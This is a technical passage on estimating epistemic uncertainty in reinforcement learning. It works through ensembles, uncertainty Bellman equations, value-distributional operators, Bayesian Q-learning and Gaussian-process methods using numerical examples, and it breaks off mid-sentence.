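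An ensemble of return distributions can estimate both terms, using the average of the members' variances for the aleatoric part and the variance of their means for the epistemic part. Suppose three networks all predict the correct even split between 0 and 2 for action B, but for C they predict certain payments of 0, 1 and 2 respectively. For B, the average variance is 1 and the means agree. For C, the average variance is 0 and the variance of the means is about 0.67. B has the higher total variance, but the variance of the means correctly identifies C as the action with more epistemic uncertainty. This works only if the networks disagree where data are scarce, which the formula does not guarantee. In *Exploring Uncertainty in Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Antonov and Dayan instead develop a Bayesian counterpart of the algorithm behind C51 and study its use for exploration.

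### Diverse projection ensembles

Zanger and colleagues create disagreement between ensemble members by having them approximate the return distribution in different ways. Some networks represent it with fixed values and others with quantiles, because the two kinds generalise differently to unfamiliar states. At each step, the agent applies the distributional Bellman operator to the average of the members' distributions, then fits each member to the result in its own format. For a fixed policy, this combined operation is a contraction as long as the fitting doesn't stretch distances enough to cancel the effect of discounting.

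Because all members learn from the same target, their disagreement shows only how well they have learned that target. If the target itself is wrong, they may all agree on the wrong answer. The agent therefore has to carry uncertainty back from later states. Let $e(s,a)$ be the Wasserstein distance between the current distribution and the fixed point, and $\delta(s,a)$ the distance between the current distribution and its own update. Zanger and colleagues prove that

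$$e(s,a) \le \delta(s,a) + \bar c\,\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[e(s',a')\big],$$

where $\bar c$ is the average factor by which the fitting may stretch distances. By the triangle inequality, the total error is at most the distance to the update plus the update's own distance from the fixed point, and that second distance comes only from errors at later states.

The inequality has the form of a Bellman equation with $\delta$ as the reward, so the agent can learn an upper bound on $e$ as a second value function. It adds a multiple of this bound to $Q$ when choosing actions. If $\delta$ is 0 in state 1 and 3 in state 2, where the episode ends, then with $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\bar c = 1$ the bonus in state 1 is 2.7. The mean can't be off by more than the Wasserstein distance, so adding the full distance gives an optimistic estimate of the value at the fixed point.

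Distances in the bound add up along a path as standard deviations do, so the bonus will be too large for a long chain of small independent errors, like the one O'Donoghue and colleagues describe. In practice the agent has to estimate $\delta$ from the average distance between its members, and this estimate has no guarantee.

Zanger and colleagues acknowledge a further problem, which is that the disagreement need not vanish at convergence. Take an action that always returns exactly 1. A network with C51's fixed values can only put half its probability on 0.8 and half on 1.2, whereas a quantile network can put all of it on 1. The two remain 0.2 apart however much data they see. For an ensemble with one network of each kind, the paper bounds this leftover disagreement by

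$$\frac{4(R_{\max}-R_{\min})}{(1-\gamma)K},$$

where $K$ is the number of fixed values or quantiles and the $R$ terms are the largest and smallest rewards. With $K = 51$ this is about 8% of the full range of possible returns. A larger $K$ reduces it, but the bonus also accumulates over time. A leftover of 0.2 at every step adds up to 2 when $\gamma = 0.9$. If all actions have the same leftover, the agent's choices don't change. If they differ, the agent may keep exploring an action that it already knows thoroughly.

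The method nevertheless explored well. The experiments included Deep Sea, a grid in which only one sequence of actions reaches the reward, at sizes up to 100 × 100 and with 10,000 episodes allowed. The agent's median number of unrewarded episodes was roughly half that of the other methods, and it used four networks while two of the others used ensembles of 20. Performance fell markedly when all members had the same format. It also fell markedly when the members were trained separately and their disagreement was used directly as the bonus. On three versions of a maze in the video game Doom, the method was the only one to find the goal in all ten runs of each. The exploration bonus in these experiments came from disagreement between return distributions, not from the width of any one of them.

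### Generative models of returns

Fixed values and quantiles are coarse, especially for rare, extreme returns. Since 2025 several groups have replaced them with the kinds of generative models used to produce images. One kind is flow matching, and *Quantile-Coupled Flow Matching for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes its basic training step. The algorithm draws a random number $z_0$ from a simple distribution and a sampled target return $y$, picks a point on the straight line between them, and trains the network to predict the direction $y - z_0$ from that point. The trained network can then move new random numbers step by step until they become samples of the return. For action B, about half would end near 0 and half near 2. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Diffusion Bridge Critics* (2026) uses a diffusion model instead and trains it to produce the return at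 any chosen quantile.

*Value Flows* (Dong, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) also estimates the variance of the return, from how strongly the flow stretches small differences in the initial random number. In training, the agent gives up to twice as much weight to transitions with a high variance. On one robot-manipulation task, the Wasserstein distance between the predicted and true distributions was a third of that for the best rival. Across 62 tasks, success rates averaged 1.3 times those of earlier methods. But on 12 tasks with a simulated robot hand, the method scored 50, while a simpler agent that learns ordinary Q-values scored 59.

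These models haven't removed the need for a separate measure of epistemic uncertainty. Dong and colleagues call their variance aleatoric and say they don't know how to separate the two kinds of uncertainty with their method. *FlowCritic* (2025) likewise uses statistics of the sampled returns to weight its policy updates. According to *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), such models also remain largely untested in online learning, where the agent is still exploring and the return distribution keeps shifting as the policy changes.

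## The view that value uncertainty should be derived from uncertainty about the environment

An agent that knew every transition probability and mean reward could calculate the Q-values of any policy, leaving no epistemic uncertainty about them. On this view, such uncertainty about Q-values therefore comes from uncertainty about the environment. The agent keeps a posterior over possible environments, repeatedly draws an environment from it, and solves the Bellman equation in each one for the policy it is evaluating. The resulting Q-values are samples from the posterior over Q-values, which O'Donoghue and colleagues define in this way.

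Suppose an action leads to a good state with probability $X$ and otherwise to a bad one, and the episode ends there with a final reward. The agent thinks $X$ is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.5, so its mean is 0.4 and its standard deviation 0.1. The bad state is worth 0. The good state is equally likely to be worth 0.8 or 1.2. If the two beliefs are independent and there is no discounting, there are four possible environments, all equally likely:

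| Chance of the good state | Worth of the good state | Q-value of the action |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.24 |
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.60 |

The Q-values average 0.4 and their variance is 0.0168, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.13.

Most problems have far too many possible environments to list, so the agent has to sample them and solve a Bellman equation for each sample. Estimating a variance accurately takes many samples. If the Q-values are normally distributed, the standard error of a variance estimated from five environments is about 70% of the true variance, and reducing it to 10% takes about 200 environments. A recursion that computed the variance by solving one or two Bellman equations would avoid most of this work.

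### Two assumptions behind the recursions

Let a hat mark a quantity that differs between sampled environments and a bar its posterior mean. Let $\hat P(s',a')$ be the chance that state $s'$ and action $a'$ follow the current state and action. This is the transition probability times the policy's probability of choosing $a'$. In any sampled environment, without discounting,

$$\hat Q(s,a) = \hat r(s,a) + \sum_{s',a'} \hat P(s',a')\,\hat Q(s',a').$$

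The sum contains products of two uncertain quantities. Their variance depends on whether environments with a high chance of reaching $s'$ also tend to be environments where $s'$ is valuable. Two assumptions remove that complication:

- The agent's beliefs about the transitions from different states and actions are independent, so learning about one tells it nothing about another. A table of separate transition counts satisfies this assumption.
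- The agent never visits a state twice in an episode. The value of the next state then depends only on later transitions, and not on the one the agent is about to make.

O'Donoghue and colleagues list the second assumption and derive independence from it, but they also need the first. If the same unknown friction affected a robot's movement in two successive states, the robot's beliefs about those movements would be dependent even if it never returned to either state. Zhou, Li and Wang (2019) state both assumptions in *Deep Model-Based Reinforcement Learning via Estimated Uncertainty and Conservative Policy Optimization*.

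Under these assumptions, the posterior mean of a Q-value equals the Q-value in the mean model. In the example, both are $0.4 \times 1 = 0.4$. The mean model gave the wrong answer for the breakable machine because the machine returns to the same state every day. Making a separate copy of every state for each time step formally removes repeated states, but the copies share the same unknown probabilities.

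### The first uncertainty Bellman equation

O'Donoghue and colleagues derive an upper bound on the variance of $\hat Q$ in three steps. If beliefs about rewards are independent of beliefs about transitions, the variance of $\hat Q(s,a)$ is the variance of the mean reward plus the variance of the sum. The second step rewrites the sum as a weighted average with weights $\bar P(s',a')$, which add up to 1. The square of an average is at most the average of the squares, so

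$$\mathrm{Var}\Big(\sum \hat P \hat Q\Big) \le \sum \bar P\; \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat P\hat Q)}{\bar P^2}.$$

In the third step, independence splits the variance of each product:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat P \hat Q) = \mathrm{Var}(\hat P)\,\mathbb{E}[\hat Q^2] + \bar P^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\hat Q).$$

Replacing $\mathbb{E}[\hat Q^2]$ with $Q_{\max}^2$, the square of the largest possible value, can only increase the right-hand side. The result is

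$$\mathrm{Var}\,\hat Q(s,a) \le \nu(s,a) + \sum_{s',a'} \bar P(s',a')\,\mathrm{Var}\,\hat Q(s',a'),$$

$$\nu(s,a) = \mathrm{Var}\,\hat r(s,a) + Q_{\max}^2 \sum_{s',a'} \frac{\mathrm{Var}\,\hat P(s',a')}{\bar P(s',a')}.$$

The term $\nu$ is the local uncertainty. The uncertainty Bellman equation replaces the inequality with an equality and calls the solution $u$:

$$u(s,a) = \nu(s,a) + \sum_{s',a'} \bar P(s',a')\,u(s',a').$$

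Backward induction shows that $u$ is never smaller than the true variance. After the last step, both are 0. Now suppose $u$ is at least the true variance at every later state. The right-hand side adds up later values with non-negative weights, so it is at least as large with $u$ as with the true variances. By the inequality, the right-hand side with the true variances is at least the true variance at the current state, so $u$ is too.

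In the example, the good state has a variance of 0.04 and the agent reaches it with a mean probability of 0.4, so that state contributes 0.016. The local uncertainty is $1.2^2 \times (0.01/0.4 + 0.01/0.6) = 0.06$. The resulting bound is 0.076, about four and a half times the true variance of 0.0168. Averaging the squares raises the figure to 0.042, and inserting the largest value, 1.2, raises it to 0.076. The paper's general formula for $Q_{\max}$, the number of steps times the largest reward, would give 2.4 instead of 1.2, which would raise the bound to 0.256.

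The bound also depends on the absolute size of the values. If the good and bad states were each worth 10 more, every Q-value would rise by 10 and the true variance would stay the same, but $Q_{\max}$ would become 11.2 and the bound would become 5.24. Markou and Rasmussen found in 2019 that the bound is loose in practice and leads to worse exploration in small tabular problems, according to *Model-Based Uncertainty in Value Functions* (Luis, Bottero and colleagues, 2023).

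An agent that stores counts in a table can easily approximate the local uncertainty. After $n$ visits to a state and action with $k$ possible next states, this uncertainty is at most $(\sigma_r^2 + Q_{\max}^2 k)/n$, where $\sigma_r^2$ is the variance of single rewards. Once the agent has estimated these constants, it needs only the visit count to compute the bound.

### Why the agent should add variances

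Many exploration methods also start from visit counts, but give the agent a bonus at each step proportional to the standard deviation of the reward estimate. In the earlier example of a single reward and an equally uncertain chain of $H$ small ones, adding up these bonuses overstates the chain's standard deviation by a factor of $\sqrt H$, while the uncertainty Bellman equation gives the correct variance for both. Because each bonus shrinks with the square root of the number of tries, the agent must try the chain $H$ times as often as the single reward before their total bonuses are equal.

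In a simulation by O'Donoghue and colleagues, $H$ was 10, the single reward had a mean of 1, and the chain's total reward had a mean of 0. One agent used the uncertainty Bellman equation with Thompson sampling, and another used summed bonuses whose size the researchers had tuned. Over 500 runs, the first agent quickly identified the better action, while the second took much longer and lost more reward. However, the test suits the equation because all the transitions were known, which made the loose part of the bound zero.

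### A tighter bound

Zhou and colleagues avoid $Q_{\max}$ by separating two sources of variance. Imagine first learning the transition probabilities at the current state and action, and only afterwards the values of the next states. The law of total variance gives

$$\mathrm{Var}\Big(\sum \hat P\hat Q\Big) = \mathrm{Var}\Big(\sum \hat P\bar Q\Big) + \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathrm{Var}\Big(\sum \hat P\hat Q \,\Big|\, \hat P\Big)\Big].$$

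In the first term, only the transitions are uncertain and the next states have their mean values. This term, plus any variance in the reward, is the new local uncertainty $w$. In the second term, the transition probabilities are fixed weights and only the next values are uncertain. The variance of a weighted average is at most the weighted average of the variances, so the second term is at most $\sum \bar P\,\mathrm{Var}(\hat Q)$. With discounting and known rewards, the equation becomes

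$$W(s,a) = \gamma^2 w(s,a) + \gamma^2 \sum_{s',a'} \bar P(s',a')\,W(s',a').$$

The factor is $\gamma^2$ because multiplying a quantity by $\gamma$ multiplies its variance by $\gamma^2$.

In the undiscounted example, $w$ is the variance of $X \times 1 + (1-X) \times 0$, which is 0.01, so the bound falls from 0.076 to $0.01 + 0.016 = 0.026$. Adding 10 to the value of both final states no longer changes the bound, because the probabilities of reaching them always add up to 1. Zhou and colleagues prove that their bound is tighter when the assumptions of both derivations hold.

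This is an ordinary Bellman equation in which the reward is local uncertainty, the transitions are those of the mean model and the discount factor is $\gamma^2$. By the usual proof, each application multiplies the error by at most $\gamma^2$, or 0.81 if $\gamma = 0.9$. Zhou and colleagues also prove, for a finite number of steps, that the iteration converges even if the local uncertainties are wrong at first, as long as they approach their correct values. This matters because an agent learns $\bar Q$, and hence $w$, while solving for $W$.

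For larger problems, the method represents the posterior by an ensemble of neural networks that each predict one next state and reward. At every step of a simulated trajectory, the agent adds each network's predicted reward to the estimated value of its predicted state. The variance of these totals across the networks is the local uncertainty. Adding the local uncertainties backwards from the end of the trajectory gives an estimate of $W$ at each step. The method needs one value network, whereas estimating the variance directly would require a value function for every model.

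However, networks that each predict a single outcome can't distinguish chance from ignorance. To represent a mean probability of 0.4, two of five networks would have to predict the good state and three the bad one. The local uncertainty would then be 0.24 instead of 0.01, and it would stay at 0.24 even if the agent learned that $X$ was exactly 0.4. The method is therefore better suited to environments with little randomness.

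### The exact equation

The bound of 0.026 is still too high because the recursion overstates how much uncertainty about the good state adds to the variance of the Q-value. Suppose the agent knew that $X$ was 0.4. The value of the good state has a standard deviation of 0.2, so the Q-value would have a standard deviation of $0.4 \times 0.2 = 0.08$ and a variance of 0.0064. The recursion gives a variance of $0.4 \times 0.04 = 0.016$ because it averages the variances of the next states. The Q-value averages their values, so an error in one state's value is multiplied by the probability of reaching that state, and the variance is multiplied by the square of that probability.

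Luis and colleagues calculate the difference exactly. Let $\hat D = \hat Q - \bar Q$ be the amount by which a sampled environment's next value differs from its posterior mean. For fixed weights, the average of the squared differences exceeds the square of the average difference by the variance of the differences. The excess in Zhou and colleagues' bound at one step is therefore

$$g(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}_{s',a'}(\hat D(s',a'))\big],$$

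where the variance covers chance in the next state and action within one environment, and the expectation averages over environments. Subtracting it gives an equation whose solution is the posterior variance itself:

$$U(s,a) = \gamma^2\big(w(s,a) - g(s,a)\big) + \gamma^2 \sum_{s',a'} \bar P(s',a')\,U(s',a').$$

In the example, $\hat D$ is 0.2 or −0.2 in the good state and 0 in the bad one. Its variance within an environment is $0.04\,X(1-X)$. The average of $X(1-X)$ over the two possible values of $X$ is 0.23, so $g = 0.0092$.

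| Method | Local uncertainty | Carried back from the good state | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Donoghue and colleagues | 0.06 | 0.016 | 0.076 |
| Zhou and colleagues | 0.01 | 0.016 | 0.026 |
| Luis and colleagues | 0.0008 | 0.016 | 0.0168 |

The correction $g$ is 0 if the agent knows the values of the next states, or if the policy and all possible environments are deterministic. It is large when the next state depends heavily on chance and the agent is unsure of the values of the possible next states.

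Luis and colleagues also write the exact local uncertainty as the total variance of the next state's mean value in the mean model, minus the average variance that chance produces in the sampled environments. Here that is $0.24 - 0.2392 = 0.0008$ again. Subtracting two nearly equal estimates can magnify their errors. For example, a 1% error in 0.24 is three times the result. The implementation instead computes $w - g$, here $0.01 - 0.0092$, which is less sensitive to estimation errors.

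The local uncertainty can be negative. If the agent knows that $X$ is 0.4, then $w = 0$ and $g = 0.0096$, so the local uncertainty is −0.0096. Adding this to 0.016 gives the correct 0.0064. In a small example with two uncertain transition probabilities, Luis and colleagues obtain a local uncertainty of −0.6 at the starting state. The exact variance there is 15.7, whereas Zhou and colleagues' equation gives 21.3, which is about 36% too high.

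When the assumptions fail, negative local uncertainties can make the computed variance negative. The assumptions can fail even with tables, because the usual prior over transitions, the Dirichlet distribution, gives some probability to every next state, including states the agent has already visited. Luis and colleagues therefore normally replace negative local uncertainties with 0. Under the two assumptions, the result lies between the exact variance and the earlier bound. But if $X$ is known, clipping removes the entire improvement, and the equation returns 0.016, the same as the earlier bound. In an exploration test where states never repeat, they allowed local uncertainties as low as −0.05 and got better performance.

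The exact equation still requires the agent to sample environments, because computing $g$ requires the values in each one. With $N$ samples, the agent solves $N+2$ Bellman equations. Taking the variance of the sampled Q-values directly requires $N+1$ if the agent also computes their mean separately, and the equation of Zhou and colleagues requires two. The exact equation is therefore useful only if it gives a better estimate from the same samples. Luis and colleagues suggest that it does, because local uncertainties are small and may be less sensitive to the number of samples than the variance of whole Q-values. In their exploration tests, agents using the direct variance depended more on the ensemble size. This supports the suggestion only indirectly, since the tests measured the agents' performance, not how close each estimate was to the true variance.

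### From the variance to the whole distribution

Two beliefs with the same mean and variance can give different chances that a value falls below some threshold. The owner who thought the machine's Q-value was equally likely to be about 3.6 or 10 had a belief with a mean of 6.8 and a standard deviation of 3.2. Under that belief, there is a 50% chance that the machine is worth less than the sale price of 5. Under a bell curve with the same mean and variance, the chance is about 29%. O'Donoghue and colleagues use such a bell curve for Thompson sampling, on the grounds that posteriors approach this shape as data accumulate, so the approximation is least reliable when the agent has little data.

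Luis and colleagues instead propose an operator for the whole value distribution, which they define for the values of states under a fixed policy. The same method applies to Q-values. Let $\hat V(s)$ be the value of state $s$ in a sampled environment, and let $\hat P(s')$ now be the chance of moving from $s$ to $s'$ under the policy. Then

$$\hat V(s) = r(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \hat P(s')\,\hat V(s').$$

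The value-distributional Bellman operator starts with a guessed distribution of values. It draws transition probabilities from the posterior and, independently, a value for each next state from the guess. It averages these values, weighted by the transition probabilities, then multiplies the average by $\gamma$ and adds the reward. The distribution of the results is the new guess.

In the example, the operator turns the beliefs about the final states into the four Q-values 0.24, 0.36, 0.40 and 0.60, each with probability 0.25. The distributional Bellman operator for returns, applied to the mean model, would give 0 with probability 0.6 and 0.8 or 1.2 with probability 0.2 each. It mixes the distributions of the next states, as if picking one next state at random, whereas the value-distributional operator averages the next values within each environment. (The paper also gives a formula for single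 states that mixes over next states. When the transitions are known, that formula produces the return distribution, so the version to use is the one that averages.)

The operator is a contraction in Wasserstein distance under the same independence conditions. The proof resembles the one for returns, except that the transition probabilities are now uncertain too. Because these probabilities are independent of the next states' values, using them to average those values still can't increase the largest distance, and each application of the operator multiplies that distance by at most $\gamma$. Luis and colleagues also assume that every episode ends within a fixed number of steps, and conclude that repeatedly applying the operator to any bounded initial guess converges to the true value distribution.

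### Epistemic Quantile-Regression

To store the distribution, Luis and colleagues use quantiles, as Dabney and colleagues did for returns. With ten quantiles, each state has ten numbers that estimate the 5%, 15% and so on up to the 95% points of its value distribution. Their algorithm, Epistemic Quantile-Regression, repeats the following steps:

1. Draw one environment from the posterior.
2. For each state and each quantile number $j$, compute a target by averaging the $j$-th quantiles of the next states with that environment's transition probabilities, then discounting and adding the reward.
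3. Move each quantile estimate up or down according to the share of targets that lie below it.

For instance, if 70% of the targets lie below the current estimate of the median and the learning rate is 0.1, the estimate falls by an average of $0.1 \times (0.7 - 0.5) = 0.02$ per update. The average change is zero when half of the targets lie on each side.

The averaging in step 2 removes the uncertainty due to chance. If the algorithm used a single random next state, the quantiles would also include randomness within an environment. However, the step averages the same quantile number across all next states, which treats their high values as occurring together. For example, if two equally likely next states have independent values that are 0 or 2 with equal probability, their average has a variance of 0.5, but targets computed this way have a variance of 1.

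Luis and colleagues tested the algorithm in two small problems where they could compute the correct distribution separately. In the simpler one, they chose beliefs about a transition probability that produced a bell-shaped, a two-peaked and a heavy-tailed value distribution. With ten quantiles and both assumptions satisfied, the errors fluctuated near zero for all three shapes. The errors grew steadily as the researchers made repeated visits more likely, but stayed fairly small.

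The other test used a gridworld with three connected rooms of 5 × 5 cells, where an agent can return to earlier cells. The researchers found the optimal policy, collected data with it, and estimated 100 quantiles of its value at the starting state. The estimates were close to the correct distribution both after one episode, when the posterior was wide, and after 100 episodes, when it was narrow. The errors were usually smallest near the median and largest at the extremes, which could matter to an agent that acts on a very low or very high quantile. Some error remained however long the algorithm ran, which Luis and colleagues attribute to repeated states. Both tests measure how accurately the algorithm turns a given posterior over environments into a distribution of values, not whether the posterior itself is reasonable.

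For continuous control problems, an ensemble of neural networks replaces the posterior, and the algorithm approximates the average over next states by sampling from each network. Luis and colleagues used 25 samples of the next state and action for each prediction. With only one sample, the target again varies by chance, and agents that explored optimistically performed worse. The averaged target also accounted for most of the method's advantage over a similar agent trained on single simulated transitions.

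### Trouble with neural networks

Neural networks do not satisfy the assumptions behind any of these equations. A network uses the same weights for all states, so new data about one state changes its predictions for others, and beliefs about different states are no longer independent. O'Donoghue and colleagues' own network, which improved on a standard agent in most Atari games, doesn't keep a posterior over environments. It uses the last hidden layer as features to estimate local uncertainty from how often the agent has visited similar states. A second output learns to predict the total uncertainty, using as its target the local uncertainty plus $\gamma^2$ times the predicted uncertainty at the next step. O'Donoghue and colleagues acknowledge that the policy keeps changing, states can repeat and the local uncertainty is only approximate, which they say puts the method "firmly in the territory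 of heuristic".

Luis and colleagues first applied their exact equation with an ensemble of environment models, a separate Q-network for each model, and another network that predicted the variance $U$. The variance network sometimes collapsed when rewards were rare, so they added a penalty for negative outputs. *Model-Based Epistemic Variance of Values for Risk-Aware Policy Optimization* (Luis, Bottero and colleagues, 2023), an extended version of that work, describes a more basic problem. The variance network had difficulty learning because the local uncertainty in many environments averaged only about 0.001, even when the individual Q-networks disagreed strongly.

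The local uncertainty $w$ measures how much the models' predicted next states differ in mean value. If the models make similar predictions, or if the mean value changes little between the states they predict, $w$ is close to 0. For example, one Q-network might predict values that rise from left to right while another predicts values that fall by the same amount. Their average is flat, so $w$ is 0 whichever next states the models predict. Small local uncertainties can add up over many steps, but discounting limits the total. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the effective horizon for variances is $1/(1 - 0.99^2)$, or about 50 steps. A local uncertainty of 0.001 at every step then adds up to a variance of about 0.05, or a standard deviation of 0.22. If the Q-networks differ by much more than this, the equation can't account for their disagreement.

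Luis and colleagues replace the local uncertainty with the variance of the Q-networks' predictions at the current state and action. This variance is larger, and it takes less computation because it requires no predictions from the environment models. The equation is then no longer exact, because the variance of a Q-value already includes uncertainty about later states and the recursion adds the later states' variances again. Without discounting, the result is an upper bound, but it can be loose. In the example it is $0.0168 + 0.016 = 0.0328$, higher than the bound of Zhou and colleagues.

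Longer sequences make the double counting worse. For the earlier chain of ten rewards, whose total has a variance of 0.01, the replacement adds the variance of all ten remaining rewards at the first step, of nine at the second, and so on, which comes to 0.055. The standard deviation is then 0.23 instead of 0.1, while adding standard deviations would give 0.32. The replacement still worked better than the direct variance in most of the exploration tasks that Luis and colleagues tried, and a larger exploration signal can help an agent even when it overstates the variance.

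## The view that the Q-function should be learned as a distribution

An agent that chooses actions by their value only needs to know how much each action is worth and, to explore or act cautiously, how uncertain that value is. It doesn't have to predict what will happen next. *Bayesian Model-Free Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Van der Vaart, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car. An agent that models its environment might have to learn how the tyres grip the road, while a model-free agent learns directly which actions bring the car to its destination. Values also take less space to represent. In the earlier case of ten states and two actions, the belief about transitions needed 200 counts, but there are only 20 Q-values. If the state is a camera image, a transition model has to predict thousands of pixels, while a Q-function predicts one number per action.

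Engel, Mannor and Meir argue in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Process Temporal Difference Methods* that earlier Bayesian methods could handle only finite and usually small problems, because they kept a distribution over the transition model. Engel and colleagues instead put the prior on the value function. This also reduces the computation needed to choose actions. Janz, Hron and colleagues (2018) point out in *Successor Uncertainties* that an agent that samples an environment must then solve it, whereas an agent that samples a Q-function can take the action with the highest sampled value.

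Without a model of the environment, the designer has to make two more choices. The first is the likelihood, the probability of the data under each hypothesis, which Bayes' rule requires. A hypothesis about the environment provides it by giving the probability of every reward and next state, but a hypothesis about Q-values doesn't, because the agent never observes a Q-value. The second is which policy or policies the Q-values describe. A sampled environment has its own optimal policy, but a distribution over Q-functions has no clear meaning until the designer makes this choice.

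### Bayesian Q-learning

In 1998, Dearden, Friedman and Russell, in *Bayesian Q-learning*, replaced every entry in a table of Q-values with a belief. They assume that the return from each state and action follows a bell curve, and that the agent knows neither its mean, which is the Q-value, nor its variance. A normal-gamma distribution describes the belief about both with four numbers. $\mu_0$ is the best guess of the mean, $\lambda$ is the number of observations this guess is worth, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ describe the belief about the variance of returns. The variance of the belief about the Q-value is $\beta/(\lambda(\alpha-1))$. If the agent could observe a full return $x$, the new values would be

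$$\mu_0' = \frac{\lambda\mu_0 + x}{\lambda+1}, \quad \lambda' = \lambda+1, \quad \alpha' = \alpha+\tfrac12, \quad \beta' = \beta + \frac{\lambda(x-\mu_0)^2}{2(\lambda+1)}.$$

The agent sees only one reward and the next state, so it has to estimate the rest of the return from its belief about that state. In moment updating, it calculates the mean and the mean square of $r + \gamma x$ over its belief about the next return $x$. It then updates as if it had observed one return with that mean and mean square.

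Dearden and colleagues warn that this makes the agent overconfident. Suppose that state 1 always leads to state 2 without any reward or discounting, and that the belief about each state's value has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 ($\lambda = 1$, $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$). The agent takes this step 100 times but learns nothing more about state 2. The two states have the same value, so the variance for state 1 should not approach 0 while state 2 remains uncertain. But moment updating reduces the variance for state 1 to 0.67 after one step and 0.02 after 100. The estimated variance of single returns rises from 1 to about 2 because the update treats uncertainty about state 2 as randomness in the returns.

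Mixture updating, a more careful method, computes the belief the agent would hold after observing each possible next return, then averages these beliefs, weighted by the probability of each return. In the example, the variance for state 1 is still 1 after the first step. The average is no longer a normal-gamma distribution, so the agent has to fit a new normal-gamma to it by numerical integration. The method still treats each guess about state 2 as new evidence, so even if the agent kept the exact mixtures, the variance would fall to about 0.04 after 100 steps.

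The convergence theorems cover only moment updating. If the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, the means converge to the optimal Q-values and the variances to 0. Dearden and colleagues conjecture that the means also converge under mixture updating. Convergence in the limit doesn't rule out beliefs that narrow much too early.

The agent can use these beliefs to calculate the value of perfect information about an action, which is the expected gain from learning its exact Q-value. Suppose action A always gives a reward of 1, and the agent estimates the mean reward of action C to be 1, with a standard deviation of 1. Half the time, C would turn out to be worse and the agent would still take A. Otherwise, the agent would take C and gain 0.8 on average, so the information is worth 0.4. The agent adds this to C's estimated value, which gives C a score of 1.4 and A a score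 of 1.

In a maze with 264 states, this rule earned an average reward of 818 over the first 20,000 steps with mixture updating and 403 with moment updating. With Thompson sampling, mixture updating did slightly worse than moment updating in the maze and clearly worse on a short chain, where it earned 1,210 against 1,481. Each figure is an average over only ten runs, but mixture updating's more cautious variance estimates evidently did not help every exploration rule.

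### Gaussian process temporal-difference learning

Bayesian Q-learning keeps a separate belief for each table entry, even though the Bellman equation ties the values together. Engel, Mannor and Meir (2005), in *Reinforcement learning with Gaussian processes*, build that tie into the likelihood. For a fixed policy, the return from a state and action is the Q-value plus a random deviation due to luck. Rearranging the equation for returns then gives

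$$r = Q(s,a) - \gamma Q(s',a') + N,$$

where $N$ is the deviation at the current step minus $\gamma$ times the deviation at the next. The observed reward is therefore a noisy difference of two unknown values. There is no target, because the agent does not treat either value as known while it learns the other.

The prior is a Gaussian process, which means that the agent's beliefs about the values of any finite set of states and actions form a joint bell curve. A function called a kernel sets how strongly the values of similar states and actions correlate. Let $K$ be the matrix of prior covariances for the visited pairs, $\Sigma$ the covariance of the noise, and $H$ a matrix whose rows each contain a 1 and a $-\gamma$ in the appropriate places. If the prior mean is 0, Bayes' rule gives

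$$\text{mean} = KH^\top(HKH^\top+\Sigma)^{-1}\mathbf r, \qquad \text{covariance} = K - KH^\top(HKH^\top+\Sigma)^{-1}HK.$$

Suppose the values of states 1 and 2 have independent priors with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the step between them is deterministic. If the agent observes a reward of 0, it learns only that the two values are equal. Each then has a variance of 0.5, and repeating the step does not change this. The two beliefs are now perfectly correlated, so if the agent learns that state 2 is worth 3, its estimate for state 1 becomes 3 without another visit.

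Random transitions complicate this. An earlier version of the method, from 2003, treated the noise at each step as independent, which is correct only if transitions are deterministic. In a random walk over ten states, its estimates converged to wrong values if the policy sometimes stepped backwards. The 2005 version instead assumes that the deviations are independent. Successive noise terms then share a deviation, so they are correlated, and $\Sigma = \sigma^2HH^\top$. Its estimates were consistent in the same test.

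Engel and colleagues show that, for complete episodes, the corrected model is equivalent to ordinary Gaussian process regression on the observed returns. This removes part of the benefit of treating the two values jointly, because later episodes that start in state 2 no longer affect the estimate for state 1 unless the kernel links the two states. The model also treats returns from overlapping parts of an episode as independent, though they usually aren't.

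The covariance formula doesn't contain the rewards, so with a fixed kernel and noise level, a surprising reward changes the estimate but not its computed uncertainty. The exact calculation involves a matrix that grows with every step, so the algorithm keeps only a set of representative state-action pairs. In a maze with continuous positions and directions, 150 to 160 pairs were enough. The derivation assumes that the policy being evaluated is fixed. With a maximum over next actions, the reward would no longer be a linear function of the unknown values, and the posterior would no longer be Gaussian.

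### The likelihood that neural-network methods share

Most methods for neural networks go back to targets. Let $\theta$ be the weights of the Q-network and $\theta'$ those of the target network. According to van der Vaart and colleagues, several of these methods assume that temporal-difference errors are Gaussian once the target weights are given:

$$p(D\mid\theta,\theta') \propto \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{(s,a,r,s')\in D}\big[Q_\theta(s,a) - r - \gamma\max_{a'}Q_{\theta'}(s',a')\big]^2\Big).$$

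Multiplying by a prior over the weights gives the posterior

$$p(\theta\mid D,\theta') \propto p(D\mid\theta,\theta')\,p(\theta).$$

The weights that maximise this likelihood also minimise the squared error of ordinary deep Q-learning. A Gaussian prior adds a penalty on large weights, which many training programs already use. The assumption is therefore convenient, but it does not follow from the definition of a Markov decision process, and van der Vaart's statistical tests rejected it on every benchmark tried. The methods differ in how they approximate the posterior and in which target weights they use.

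### Ensembles and prior functions

Bootstrapped DQN, which Osband and colleagues introduced in 2016, trains several Q-networks, each with its own target network. At the start of each episode, the agent picks one network at random and acts greedily on its Q-values until the episode ends.

The separate targets carry uncertainty back from each state to the states that lead to it. In the earlier example, state 1 leads to state 2, which has an estimated value of 10 with a standard deviation of 3. Two networks that value state 2 at 7 and 13 learn values of 6.3 and 11.7 for state 1, which gives the correct standard deviation of 2.7. With a shared target, both would learn 9.

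The networks still need a reason to disagree in the first place. One source is to train each on a different random subset of the data. Another is to give each network $i$ a randomised prior function $P_i$, a second network with random weights that never change. The agent adds its output to that of the trained network everywhere, including in the target:

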